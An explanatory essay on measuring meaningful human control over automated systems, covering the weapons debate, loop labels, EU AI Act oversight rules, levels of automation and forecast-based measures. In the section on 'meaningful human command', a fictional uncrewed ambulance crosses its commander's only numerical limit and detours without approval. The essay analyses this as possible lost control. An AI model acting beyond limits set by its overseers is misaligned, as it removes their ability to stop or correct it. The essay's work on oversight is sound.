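# Measuring Meaningful Human Control as a Matter of Degree

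## What meaningful human control means and where the loop labels came from

Meaningful human control means that people have enough control over an automated system to steer its behavior and answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers now also apply it to cars, medical software and hiring tools, and the same questions arise for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. An older and simpler vocabulary, still common in official language, sorts systems by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

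Those labels can hide large differences in control. Suppose two offices use the same software to recommend which benefit claims to refuse, and neither office refuses a claim until a reviewer has signed. In the first office, the reviewer has an hour for each claim, evidence that does not come from the software, and the power to reject the recommendation. In the second, the reviewer has a few seconds and sees only the recommendation. Both reviewers are in the loop because no claim is refused without their signature, but the second has hardly any control over which claims are refused. Reviews that short do occur in practice. Researchers who want to replace the labels with measures start from cases like this one.

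### Origin of the term

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against weapons that harm civilians, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. In its papers that year, it asked governments to require such control over individual attacks, which is stricter than requiring control over a weapon in general. The operator would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, would have to start the attack by a positive act, and would be accountable for it. In later papers, Article 36 reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and the second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. The second premise closely describes the hurried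 reviewer, so the word "meaningful" was meant from the start to exclude a kind of human presence that "in the loop" allows.

The United States had already chosen different wording in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which was issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Both versions say that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment once, when deciding to launch, whereas "control" suggests influence over the weapon that continues after launch. The US delegation told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment over the use of force does not have to mean manual control. The American phrase implies that there are levels of judgment, but the directive gives no scale for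 measuring them.

The two vocabularies came together in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that regulates weapons type by type. Its members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2025 the group's chair was working with a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is the subject of a background paper from the chair listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Delegations were still debating what the phrase meant that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross has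 kept the original term and put it in the title of a statement on 18 November 2026, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

Outside the military, the term spread first to machines that can injure people. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier work that applied it to automated vehicles, convoys of self-driving trucks, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and the moderation of social media. The paper also records the standing complaints that the term is poorly defined, ignores the setting in which a system operates, and gives designers nothing concrete to do.

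### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these labels is the control loop of engineering, in which a controller reads the state of a system, acts on it and reads the state again. Military planners borrowed the image for drones. In a 2009 plan, the US Air Force predicted that people would move from being in the loop to being on it, monitoring how the machine carried out certain decisions. In 2012, Human Rights Watch established the three labels for the weapons debate. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and applies force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without any human input.

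These definitions place a person somewhere near a process, and people can easily disagree about where. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining the labels by what the person causes instead. On their definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution, so the human works as a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without that human's contribution, but the human could intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. This human works as a switch. The test is counterfactual, since it depends on whether the process would still produce decisions if the person were removed. In the widely used levels of automation, which range from full human control to full machine control, moving from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless the human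 vetoes" is just another step, but for Baum and Laux it changes the kind of role the person has.

The test settles some cases that the older labels leave vague. A supervisor who must sign off each output is in the loop, however routine the signature has become, because the output cannot proceed without it. A supervisor who watches the same outputs and deliberately lets them pass is on the loop. Watching makes no causal difference to an output that passes, but it means the supervisor would have stopped a faulty one.

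On-the-loop control also comes in several forms, which differ in when the person acts. In the synchronous form, the person watches the system run and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous form, the person reviews logs or audits at intervals and corrects the system's future behavior. In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits and permissions before the system runs and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. The first two forms differ in whether the person can still change a decision before it takes effect, not in how much time passes. A nightly review is therefore synchronous if the office holds all its decisions until the review.

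| Role | When the person acts | Can the person change the decision at hand? | Example from a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before the decision takes effect, every time | Yes | The driver must confirm a lane change |
| On the loop, synchronous | While the system runs | Yes, if there is time | The driver can override the car's choice of route |
| On the loop, asynchronous | At intervals, afterwards | No, only later decisions | An engineer reviews a week of drives and adjusts the settings |
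| On the loop, anticipatory | Before the system runs | No, only the range of decisions open to it | Someone sets the sensitivity of the emergency brake |

All the examples except the engineer's weekly review come from Baum and Laux. They also use the car to argue that "in the loop" means little until somebody says which decision it refers to, because one person can hold several of these roles in one vehicle. The same problem arises with weapons. An operator who launches a munition that then searches an area for vehicles is a gate for the launch but may have no influence on which vehicle it hits. A government that calls the weapon human-in-the-loop and a critic who calls it out of the loop can both be right, because the government is describing the launch and the critic is describing the choice of target.

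Baum and Laux expect the balance to shift towards the anticipatory form for AI agents. An agent may act too fast, too opaquely and at too large a scale for anyone to catch individual actions, but limits set beforehand can still hold. They argue this from the structure of the problem and offer no test of it. The shift also changes what to measure, from whether a person judged a decision well to whether the limits were good.

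The causal test cannot tell the two benefit reviewers apart, because both are gates. The bar for being on the loop is even lower. The definition requires only that some intervention be possible, so a supervisor who could catch one fault in a thousand would meet it. Baum and Laux call their categories descriptive, and say that a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. They add a second dimension that does apply to the reviewers: whether a person forms a judgment independently of the machine or through it. A radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history alongside the software's flags judges independently, while a surgeon who can see the organs beneath the tissue only on an augmented-reality display judges through the machine. The reviewer with independent evidence can check the software in a way that the reviewer who sees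 only its recommendation cannot.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers approached meaningful human control through the idea of responsibility. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They adapted them from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for conduct that responds to reasons and is their own.

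The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, which tracks temperature but not humidity because its mercury moves only when the temperature changes. Similarly, a benefits system tracks the right reasons if its decisions change when a claimant turns out to have missed an appointment because of illness, but do not depend on the claimant's postcode. "System" here means the people and the software together, so the first office may meet the condition because its reviewer catches what the software misses.

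The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with the system. Someone supervising an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would lack that understanding.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. An emergency brake acts faster than any driver, but it could still satisfy both if it responds to what drivers and pedestrians have reason to want and an engineer understands what it will do. The hurried reviewer is in the loop of a system that may satisfy neither, so the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The tracing condition is also weak protection for the person at the screen, because one knowledgeable designer is enough to meet it, even if the operator understands nothing and takes the blame when something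 goes wrong.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into something that engineers can build. They arrived at four properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate, and it keeps to that domain. Carmakers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. The proposal adds where it should drive. A hammer can serve as a weapon, and its proper domain is still nails.
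2. The humans and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, that is, pictures of the situation and of each other that fit together.
3. The responsibility that a person carries is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the actions of the AI agents to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

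The group applies the properties to two invented cases. In the first, a car can usually complete a whole trip alone, and its maker advertises this. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over on request, but the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. This case falls short on the third property because the design makes it hard for the driver to meet that responsibility. In the second, an employer sets a pass mark for video interviews that software scores from candidates' faces, words and tone of voice. The employer has authority because it chooses the pass mark, but it has little understanding because it gets no explanation of the scores.

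Engineers, philosophers and designers developed the four properties through structured brainstorming. The properties are reasoned proposals, which the two cases illustrate but do not test. The group presents them as a way to help judge to what extent a system is under meaningful human control, but none has a unit or a threshold.

### What EU law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on a machine (automation bias), and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or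 something similar. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In the causal vocabulary, Article 14 mostly requires people on the loop. Baum and Laux contrast it with the older Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and which many lawyers read as requiring someone in the loop. They read Article 14 as requiring that the overseer hold a corrective position and also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. The hurried reviewer might therefore satisfy Article 22 as it is usually read but not Article 14.

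Article 14 sets no numerical standard for how quickly a stop must work, how many errors an overseer should catch or how long a review should last. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

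The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 14 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include Article 14. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

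### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with members agreeing "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on autonomous weapons over the next two years, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" in its place, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The mandate asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

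The choice of verb mattered because the CCW decides by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States wanted voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology, and a bloc of seven states, including Austria and Brazil, led the push for a binding protocol. The expert group will recommend in 2028 whether its text should be legally binding. The mandate still goes a step beyond its predecessors by asking for the instrument itself. In 2021 the members asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025).

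The conference endorsed the elements, which the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese account of the conference documents, summarises the elements. They cover weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, but not cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment. Under these elements, states should keep such weapons within a responsible human chain of command, guard against automation bias, and make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon. States should also put suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

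A rule could cap duration and area in minutes and square kilometres. The elements, as that account gives them, contain no such figure, and the group's mandate does not require one. The Red Cross committee complained in a working paper that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. The committee also said that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027.

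## Whether control comes in degrees

Neither the Geneva elements nor Article 14 says how much control is enough. Engineers began grading the division of work between people and computers long before either text. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they sorted the possible arrangements into ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the levels the form that most later writers use:

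1. The computer offers no help, and the human makes and carries out every decision.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically.
7. It acts automatically and then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only if asked.
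9. It acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts by itself and ignores the human.

A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly, because a computer may do nearly all of one job and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own position between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system gets a profile instead of one number. They proposed that designers first compare how different profiles affect human performance, then consider how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of its errors would be.

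The profile captures part of the difference between the two benefit reviewers. Both work at level 5, since a refusal takes effect once they approve it. But the hurried reviewer gets all information through the software, which puts the first two stages near the automatic end, while the other reviewer also has evidence from elsewhere. The profile doesn't record that the hurried reviewer has seconds and the other has an hour.

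The levels also measure how much of the work the computer does, not how much control the human has. A pilot flying by hand in fog without instruments is at level 1, but has less control over where the plane ends up than a pilot with a working autopilot.

### Why levels cannot be averaged

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers mean. A nominal scale only names groups, such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". An ordinal scale also ranks them. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero. On a clock, for example, two o'clock to four is as long as four to six, but four o'clock is not twice two o'clock. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a delay of ten seconds is twice as long as a delay of five.

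The ten levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but provides no unit for comparing the steps between them. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if the human does nothing, while moving from level 8 to level 9 changes who decides whether the human hears about an action.

Averaging these levels is meaningless because the scale is ordinal, so any numbering that keeps the order is as good as any other. Suppose system A works at level 5 for both of its functions, while system B works at level 2 for one and level 7 for the other. A averages 5 and B averages 4.5, so A looks more automated. Squaring every level keeps the order, but A then averages 25 and B averages 26.5, so B looks more automated. The levels rank one system above another under every such numbering only if it is at least as automated for every function and more automated for at least one.

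Averaging over time causes the same problem. A system that waits for approval for fifty minutes (level 5) and then ignores its operator for ten (level 10) has an average level of about 5.8. That is close to level 6, at which the operator has a veto, but this system's operator never had one.

Sheridan himself later said he had never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020). In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expected large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

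### A graded rule for weapons

A legal rule can still use an ordinal scale, because it only has to set a minimum level. Amoroso and Tamburrini develop such a rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They start from three roles that a human must always fill: catching failures that would otherwise harm civilians, being someone a court can hold responsible for a war crime, and ensuring that a moral agent rather than a machine makes decisions over people's lives.

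They reject requiring the same level of human control for all weapons. The Dutch government had argued that a commander's planning before an attack could provide enough control. That standard is poorly suited to Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, because civilians may enter the area in the meantime. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict because it would prohibit Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose autonomy nobody has challenged in international talks. Requiring only a human veto for every weapon would also be inadequate. Faster attack weapons would make the supervisor's role a formality, and automation bias grows worse when a person's only job is to override decisions the machine has already made.

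Their alternative is a set of if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Level 1 is the most control.

| Level | Who selects and who attacks | Where the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
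| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects and a human must approve | By agreed exception: targets that humans chose in advance, or human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it | By agreed exception: purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless time and area are so narrow that the choice of target is still the operator's |

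By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule requires any weapon, including a new kind, to meet level 1 or 2 unless states agree on an exception. The Red Cross committee's 2021 proposal also treats weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects, but it has no such default. A new kind of weapon that its bans did not cover would be lawful, subject to conditions such as supervision.

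The model's levels grade how much control the law should require for a given weapon and use. They do not measure how much control an operator actually has, so an operator who approved every target within a second would still be working at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini do call for operators who understand the weapon's limits and for displays that explain why it proposes a target, but they do not grade these requirements.

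Much also depends on judgement, including what counts as a "sufficiently structured" setting and whether a lower level leaves the three human jobs intact. For example, if an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the two authors treat every hit as the operator's choice. The British Brimstone missile can instead search a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out, and attack what it finds there. The two authors call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it, because the missile appears to choose the target. An earlier Brimstone that had only this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. The two cases differ partly in area and time, which can both be measured, but the model gives no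 figure for either.

### The objection that a scale hides differences of kind

Baum and Laux object that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of control the human has. If the operator faints or the radio link fails, nothing happens at level 5, but the system goes ahead at level 6. The move from level 2 to level 3 does not reverse the effect of inattention in this way.

The model for weapons has the same break between levels 3 and 4, with legal consequences. Amoroso and Tamburrini would sometimes allow level 3 for weapons aimed at people, but never level 4, because at level 3 someone has to look before each attack and can see whether a target is wounded or surrendering. They do not treat the five steps of their scale as equal.

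In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a study of American policy on weapons and cars, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) draw a different distinction, between direct and indirect control. Direct control is how far a system depends on a human while it operates, and indirect control is how far people can trust its performance. Testing and careful design provide indirect control. A well-tested weapon with no radio link is under more indirect control but less direct control than an erratic weapon with a constant link. Placing both on a single scale would require deciding how much testing makes up for a missing link.

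Defenders of measurement can answer that a record may have two parts. A category states which causal role the person has, and a number states how well the person fills it. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, built a measure of this form, though it grades the autonomy of machines and not human control. Their ordinal "level" records whether a robot has the abilities that a task needs and under what conditions. Their "degree" records by how much the robot beats the minimum requirements. For each ability they compute two ratios:

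- reliability = variance of the error that the task allows ÷ variance of the robot's actual error
- responsiveness = response time that the task allows ÷ the robot's actual response time

A ratio below 1 means failure and counts as zero. Otherwise the two ratios are multiplied, and a formula combines the products for all abilities into one degree.

The paper's worked example compares two invented cars in a world of motorways and towns. Car B meets every requirement in both and gets the top level, 4. Car A gets only level 2, partly because it holds its heading to within 1° and driving in towns requires 0.5°. On motorways, however, car A has a higher degree than car B, 27.5 compared with 23.5, so a reader needs both the level and the degree to choose a car for a given trip.

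A car with twice the degree is not necessarily twice as autonomous, even though the formula for the degree has a well-defined zero and steps. Halving the typical size of a car's errors, measured as a standard deviation, quadruples its reliability because the formula uses variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, while halving its response time only doubles its responsiveness. If the formula used standard deviation instead, both improvements would count the same.

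A rubber-stamp approver and an alert supervisor with a veto illustrate how the two-part record works. Suppose each handles 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The approver's system acts only after confirmation, but the approver confirms every decision, so all 50 errors take effect. The supervisor's system acts unless someone stops it, and the supervisor stops 40 of the 50 errors. If the ten levels are read as a measure of human control, the approver, at level 5, ranks above the supervisor, at level 6. The two-part record is "gate, 0%" for the approver and "switch, 80%" for the supervisor. It should also include the number of sound decisions each person stopped, since an approver who refused everything would score 100%. The category adds information about what happens when nobody is there to intervene, in which case the approver's system halts and the supervisor's lets all 50 errors through.

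Critics of rubber-stamping already describe control in degrees. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the American delegation to the Geneva talks, which said that an operator who approves strikes by reflex is exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Baum and Laux agree that such an approver oversees nothing. They describe their categories as a complement to the levels, and they define a human overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to intervene so as to "substantially" reduce the risks from AI. Judging whether a reduction is substantial requires some measure of its size. Their objection therefore counts against a single scale but still allows a number alongside the category.

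The pair does not rank every case, though. Whether a switch at 80% is better than a gate at 60% depends on how often the person will be absent and on which failure is worse. Measuring the person cannot determine which failure is worse, because that depends on the system. A halt is usually worse for a hospital ventilator, and an unchecked launch is usually worse for a missile.

### Whether "meaningful" is a threshold

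Even if control comes in degrees, the degrees may not matter. Meaningful control is supposed to determine whether an army may use a weapon and whether a commander can be guilty of a crime, and both are yes-or-no questions.

The law often draws a line on a quantity that varies continuously. Drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol, and the limit is useful even though a driver just below it is hardly safer than one just above. Measuring blood alcohol does not determine where the limit should be, and the same would be true of measuring control. Baum and Laux say that thresholds for effective oversight are hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and because effectiveness depends on the technology, people and setting together. The threshold can also vary with the stakes. The if-then rules for weapons are thresholds of this sort, set on an ordinal scale.

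Some conditions that look absolute can be made a matter of degree. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, proposes that a commander controls an outcome if two things hold in all relevantly similar situations: some order would bring the outcome about, and without that order it would not happen. This is a yes-or-no test because it requires both things to hold in every such situation. If it instead measured the share of situations in which both hold, the result would be a number from 0 to 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini already reason in a similar way when they say that a commander becomes less confident in predicting the outcome as the battlefield becomes more cluttered.

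The argument from dignity is hard to express as a matter of degree. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that when a machine picks the target, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die. A lower error rate does not answer this objection, so a record of control would need a yes or no on whether a human made that decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require all three human jobs in every case, so a strong result on one cannot make up for failure on another. A measure consistent with this requirement would set a separate minimum for each component before computing a weighted score.

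### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that militaries should treat machines as officers treat subordinates under "mission command", rather than aim for control. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to get there. Direct control depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a narrower idea, in which people write instructions for a weapon in advance, as patients write directives about their future care.

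Hepworth and colleagues explain the proposal through a fictional story. A commander under fire sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle presents three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden track and orders it to report with a recommendation before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey and stays within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is partway round.

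The story is meant to show good command, since the vehicle served the purpose of its orders. It could equally be an example of lost control, because the vehicle crossed the only numerical limit the commander had set, at the moment when nobody could stop it. A measure of command would need a rule, set beforehand, for deciding which of these it was. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines can meet four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for two of them, based mainly on how the vehicle behaves in a story they wrote.

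Their case against control is strongest if control means watching and intervening directly, as they define it. The tracking and tracing conditions never required that, and anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits beforehand, already covers much of what they call command. They add a chain of authority around the limits, which establishes who may delegate, what the machine must report and who answers for the result. Parts of this can be measured, such as how often a machine exceeds its limits and how long its commander takes to find out. Shared understanding is much harder to measure. Hepworth and colleagues report that existing studies measure it only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that there is no agreement on what it would mean for the machine to understand.

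### What a measure has to specify

The ambulance story also shows that "the degree of human control" is incomplete without specifying whose control is being measured and over which decision. The commander, the medic and the engineers who trained the vehicle each had some influence. One person can also hold two conflicting roles, and Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to act for a process to run may lose the distance needed to oversee it. Control also varied by decision, since the commander had full control over whether to send the vehicle but none over the detour when it began.

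The period over which control is measured matters as much. The commander's control over the route was high before departure and absent in the radio dead zone. Baum and Laux add that a system's running time differs for its supplier and its user. For the supplier, it lasts from the system's first use until its retirement, while for the organisation using the system, it covers only the periods when the system is processing cases. If people correct the system in a weekly review between those periods, they are correcting it during running time by the supplier's definition but not by the user's.

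Finally, a measure needs a stated type of scale, because the type determines which comparisons and calculations are valid. For the benefits office, a complete specification might be the share of wrongful refusals in one month that the reviewer on duty stops before the letters go out. This share is on a ratio scale, so 40% is twice 20%. A count of the outcomes that a person can still bring about is also on a ratio scale. A rating of oversight as "low", "medium" or "high" is ordinal, even if the words are replaced with 1, 2 and 3.

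### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when people apply it again to the same thing. If two inspectors watch the same recording of a control room and one assigns level 4 while the other assigns level 6, the scale or their training is at fault. Ambiguous categories make such disagreement more likely. Gyagenda and Roth describe an earlier trial of ten schemes for grading autonomy on six uncrewed aircraft. Only four of the schemes could place all six aircraft, and only one of those did so without ambiguity.

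Validity is the degree to which a measure records what it is meant to record, and a reliable measure can lack it. Any two inspectors will agree on whether a refusal needs a signature, but their agreement reveals little about the reviewer's control. Researchers look for several kinds of validity:

- Content validity means that the measure covers all the relevant parts of the thing. A score for control based only on how fast the stop button works leaves out whether anyone knows when to press it.
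- Construct validity means that the measure behaves as the concept implies, for instance by separating cases that clearly differ. The one unambiguous scheme in the aircraft trial failed here, because it could not tell an aircraft that worked unsupervised from a supervised one or from one flown by remote control.
- Predictive validity means that the measure forecasts a later result that matters. A score for oversight taken in January should help to predict which offices let wrongful refusals through by June. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning fault the levels of automation on this ground and call them a model of "questionable predictive value".
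- External validity means that a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Volunteers who catch most errors in a quiet half-hour test may catch far fewer on a night shift. Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems of real operating environments, where they see a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what people do.

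## Measuring whether people can predict and understand the system

To steer an automated system, people need to be able to predict and understand it to some degree. Predictability is how well they can forecast its actions. Understanding means knowing the present situation, what the system is doing, its limits and why it produced a particular output. Understanding often improves forecasts, but people can have either without the other, so testing one is not enough to establish both.

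*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States. Each participant saw political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no description of the algorithm. After some practice questions with feedback, they had to pick which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some participants could predict the algorithm without understanding it. For example, one algorithm ranked posts purely by their number of likes. Participants often thought it used retweets, replies or views, but could still predict it because posts with many likes tend to have many of those too. A post with many retweets but few likes would have misled those who thought it used retweets. Across all 25 algorithms, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory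 that had little or nothing in common with the real rule.

Another algorithm added random noise to the likes before ranking the posts. A few participants worked out the rule, but even they could not predict how the noise would affect the next pair. Participants got only slightly more than 60% of these pairs right, when guessing gives 50%. Real systems have their own sources of noise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody can precisely predict how people and AI will behave together over time in an open world. An engineer whose understanding satisfies the tracing condition may therefore still predict the system's behavior poorly.

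### Forecast tests and the Brier score

In a forecast test, a person first watches the system at work. The tester then presents new cases, so that the person can't answer from memory. For each case, the person estimates the probability that the system will take a certain action, and the tester runs the system to see whether it does.

Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office forecasts whether the software will recommend refusing each of five claims.

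| Claim | Forecast chance of refusal | Software's recommendation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Refuse | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Refuse | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | Approve | 0.49 |
| D | 20% | Approve | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | Approve | 0.01 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the average of the squared errors. Here it is 0.59 ÷ 5, or about 0.12. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

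The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule." *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) notes that forecasting researchers have long used such rules. "Proper" means that people get the best (here, lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If a reviewer believes that the chance of refusal is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. A reviewer who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% but states 100% expects 0.30.

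A low score can still mean very little if the system nearly always does the same thing. If the software refuses 1% of claims, a reviewer who forecasts 1% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without knowing anything about which claims it refuses. Testers therefore compare the score with the score of that constant forecast:

- skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score from always forecasting the average rate)

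In the example, the software refuses two of the five claims, so always forecasting a 40% chance of refusal would score 0.24. The reviewer's skill relative to that baseline is about 0.51. A skill of zero would mean that the reviewer predicts no better than the baseline.

### Longer missions, wider areas and unfamiliar inputs

The result applies only to the kind of case in the test. Suppose the next five claims come from self-employed people, a group new to both the reviewer and the software. The reviewer gives the same five forecasts as before, but the software refuses claims A and D and approves the rest. The Brier score rises from 0.12 to 0.36, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

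Forecasting further ahead has a similar effect, even when the forecaster knows everything that can be known. Consider a patrol vehicle that has a 2% chance each minute of permanently leaving its route, for reasons its operator cannot foresee. If the operator knows this figure and forecasts whether the vehicle will still be on its route, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for a forecast five minutes ahead and 0.25 for one thirty minutes ahead. For two hours ahead, the expected score improves to 0.08 because the vehicle will almost certainly have left its route by then, but the operator has no idea where it will be. A good test would therefore require the operator to forecast the vehicle's location as well as whether it will keep to its route.

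A wider area gives the system more possible targets. For example, a munition might search an area and attack one vehicle of a certain type. Brier's original formula handles such cases by adding up the squared errors for all the possible targets. If the area contains one such vehicle, the operator knows what the munition will hit, and the score is 0. With two equally likely targets the best possible expected score is 0.5, with four it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.9. The Geneva elements call for limits on duration and area but give no figures. One way to set them would be for states to agree on a score and cap the area at the largest size where trained operators still achieve it.

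### Whether people can predict language models

Popowski and colleagues proposed three conditions for an algorithm to be predictable. It has to use a concept that people would think of, use only one concept rather than several, and make the same judgements that people would make with that concept. Participants predicted 85% of pairs correctly when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. The two groups of algorithms did not overlap. Participants predicted 79.6% of pairs correctly for the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions, and 61.6% for the easiest of the others.

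Computational complexity mattered much less. One of the predictable rankings was by writing quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. Ranking posts by the proportion of odd digits in their likes and other counts takes only simple arithmetic, but participants hardly did better than chance because people would not think of that rule. The result is encouraging for people who oversee language models, but participants only chose between two posts, a few minutes after training. An agent that takes hundreds of steps and reacts to what it finds is much harder to predict.

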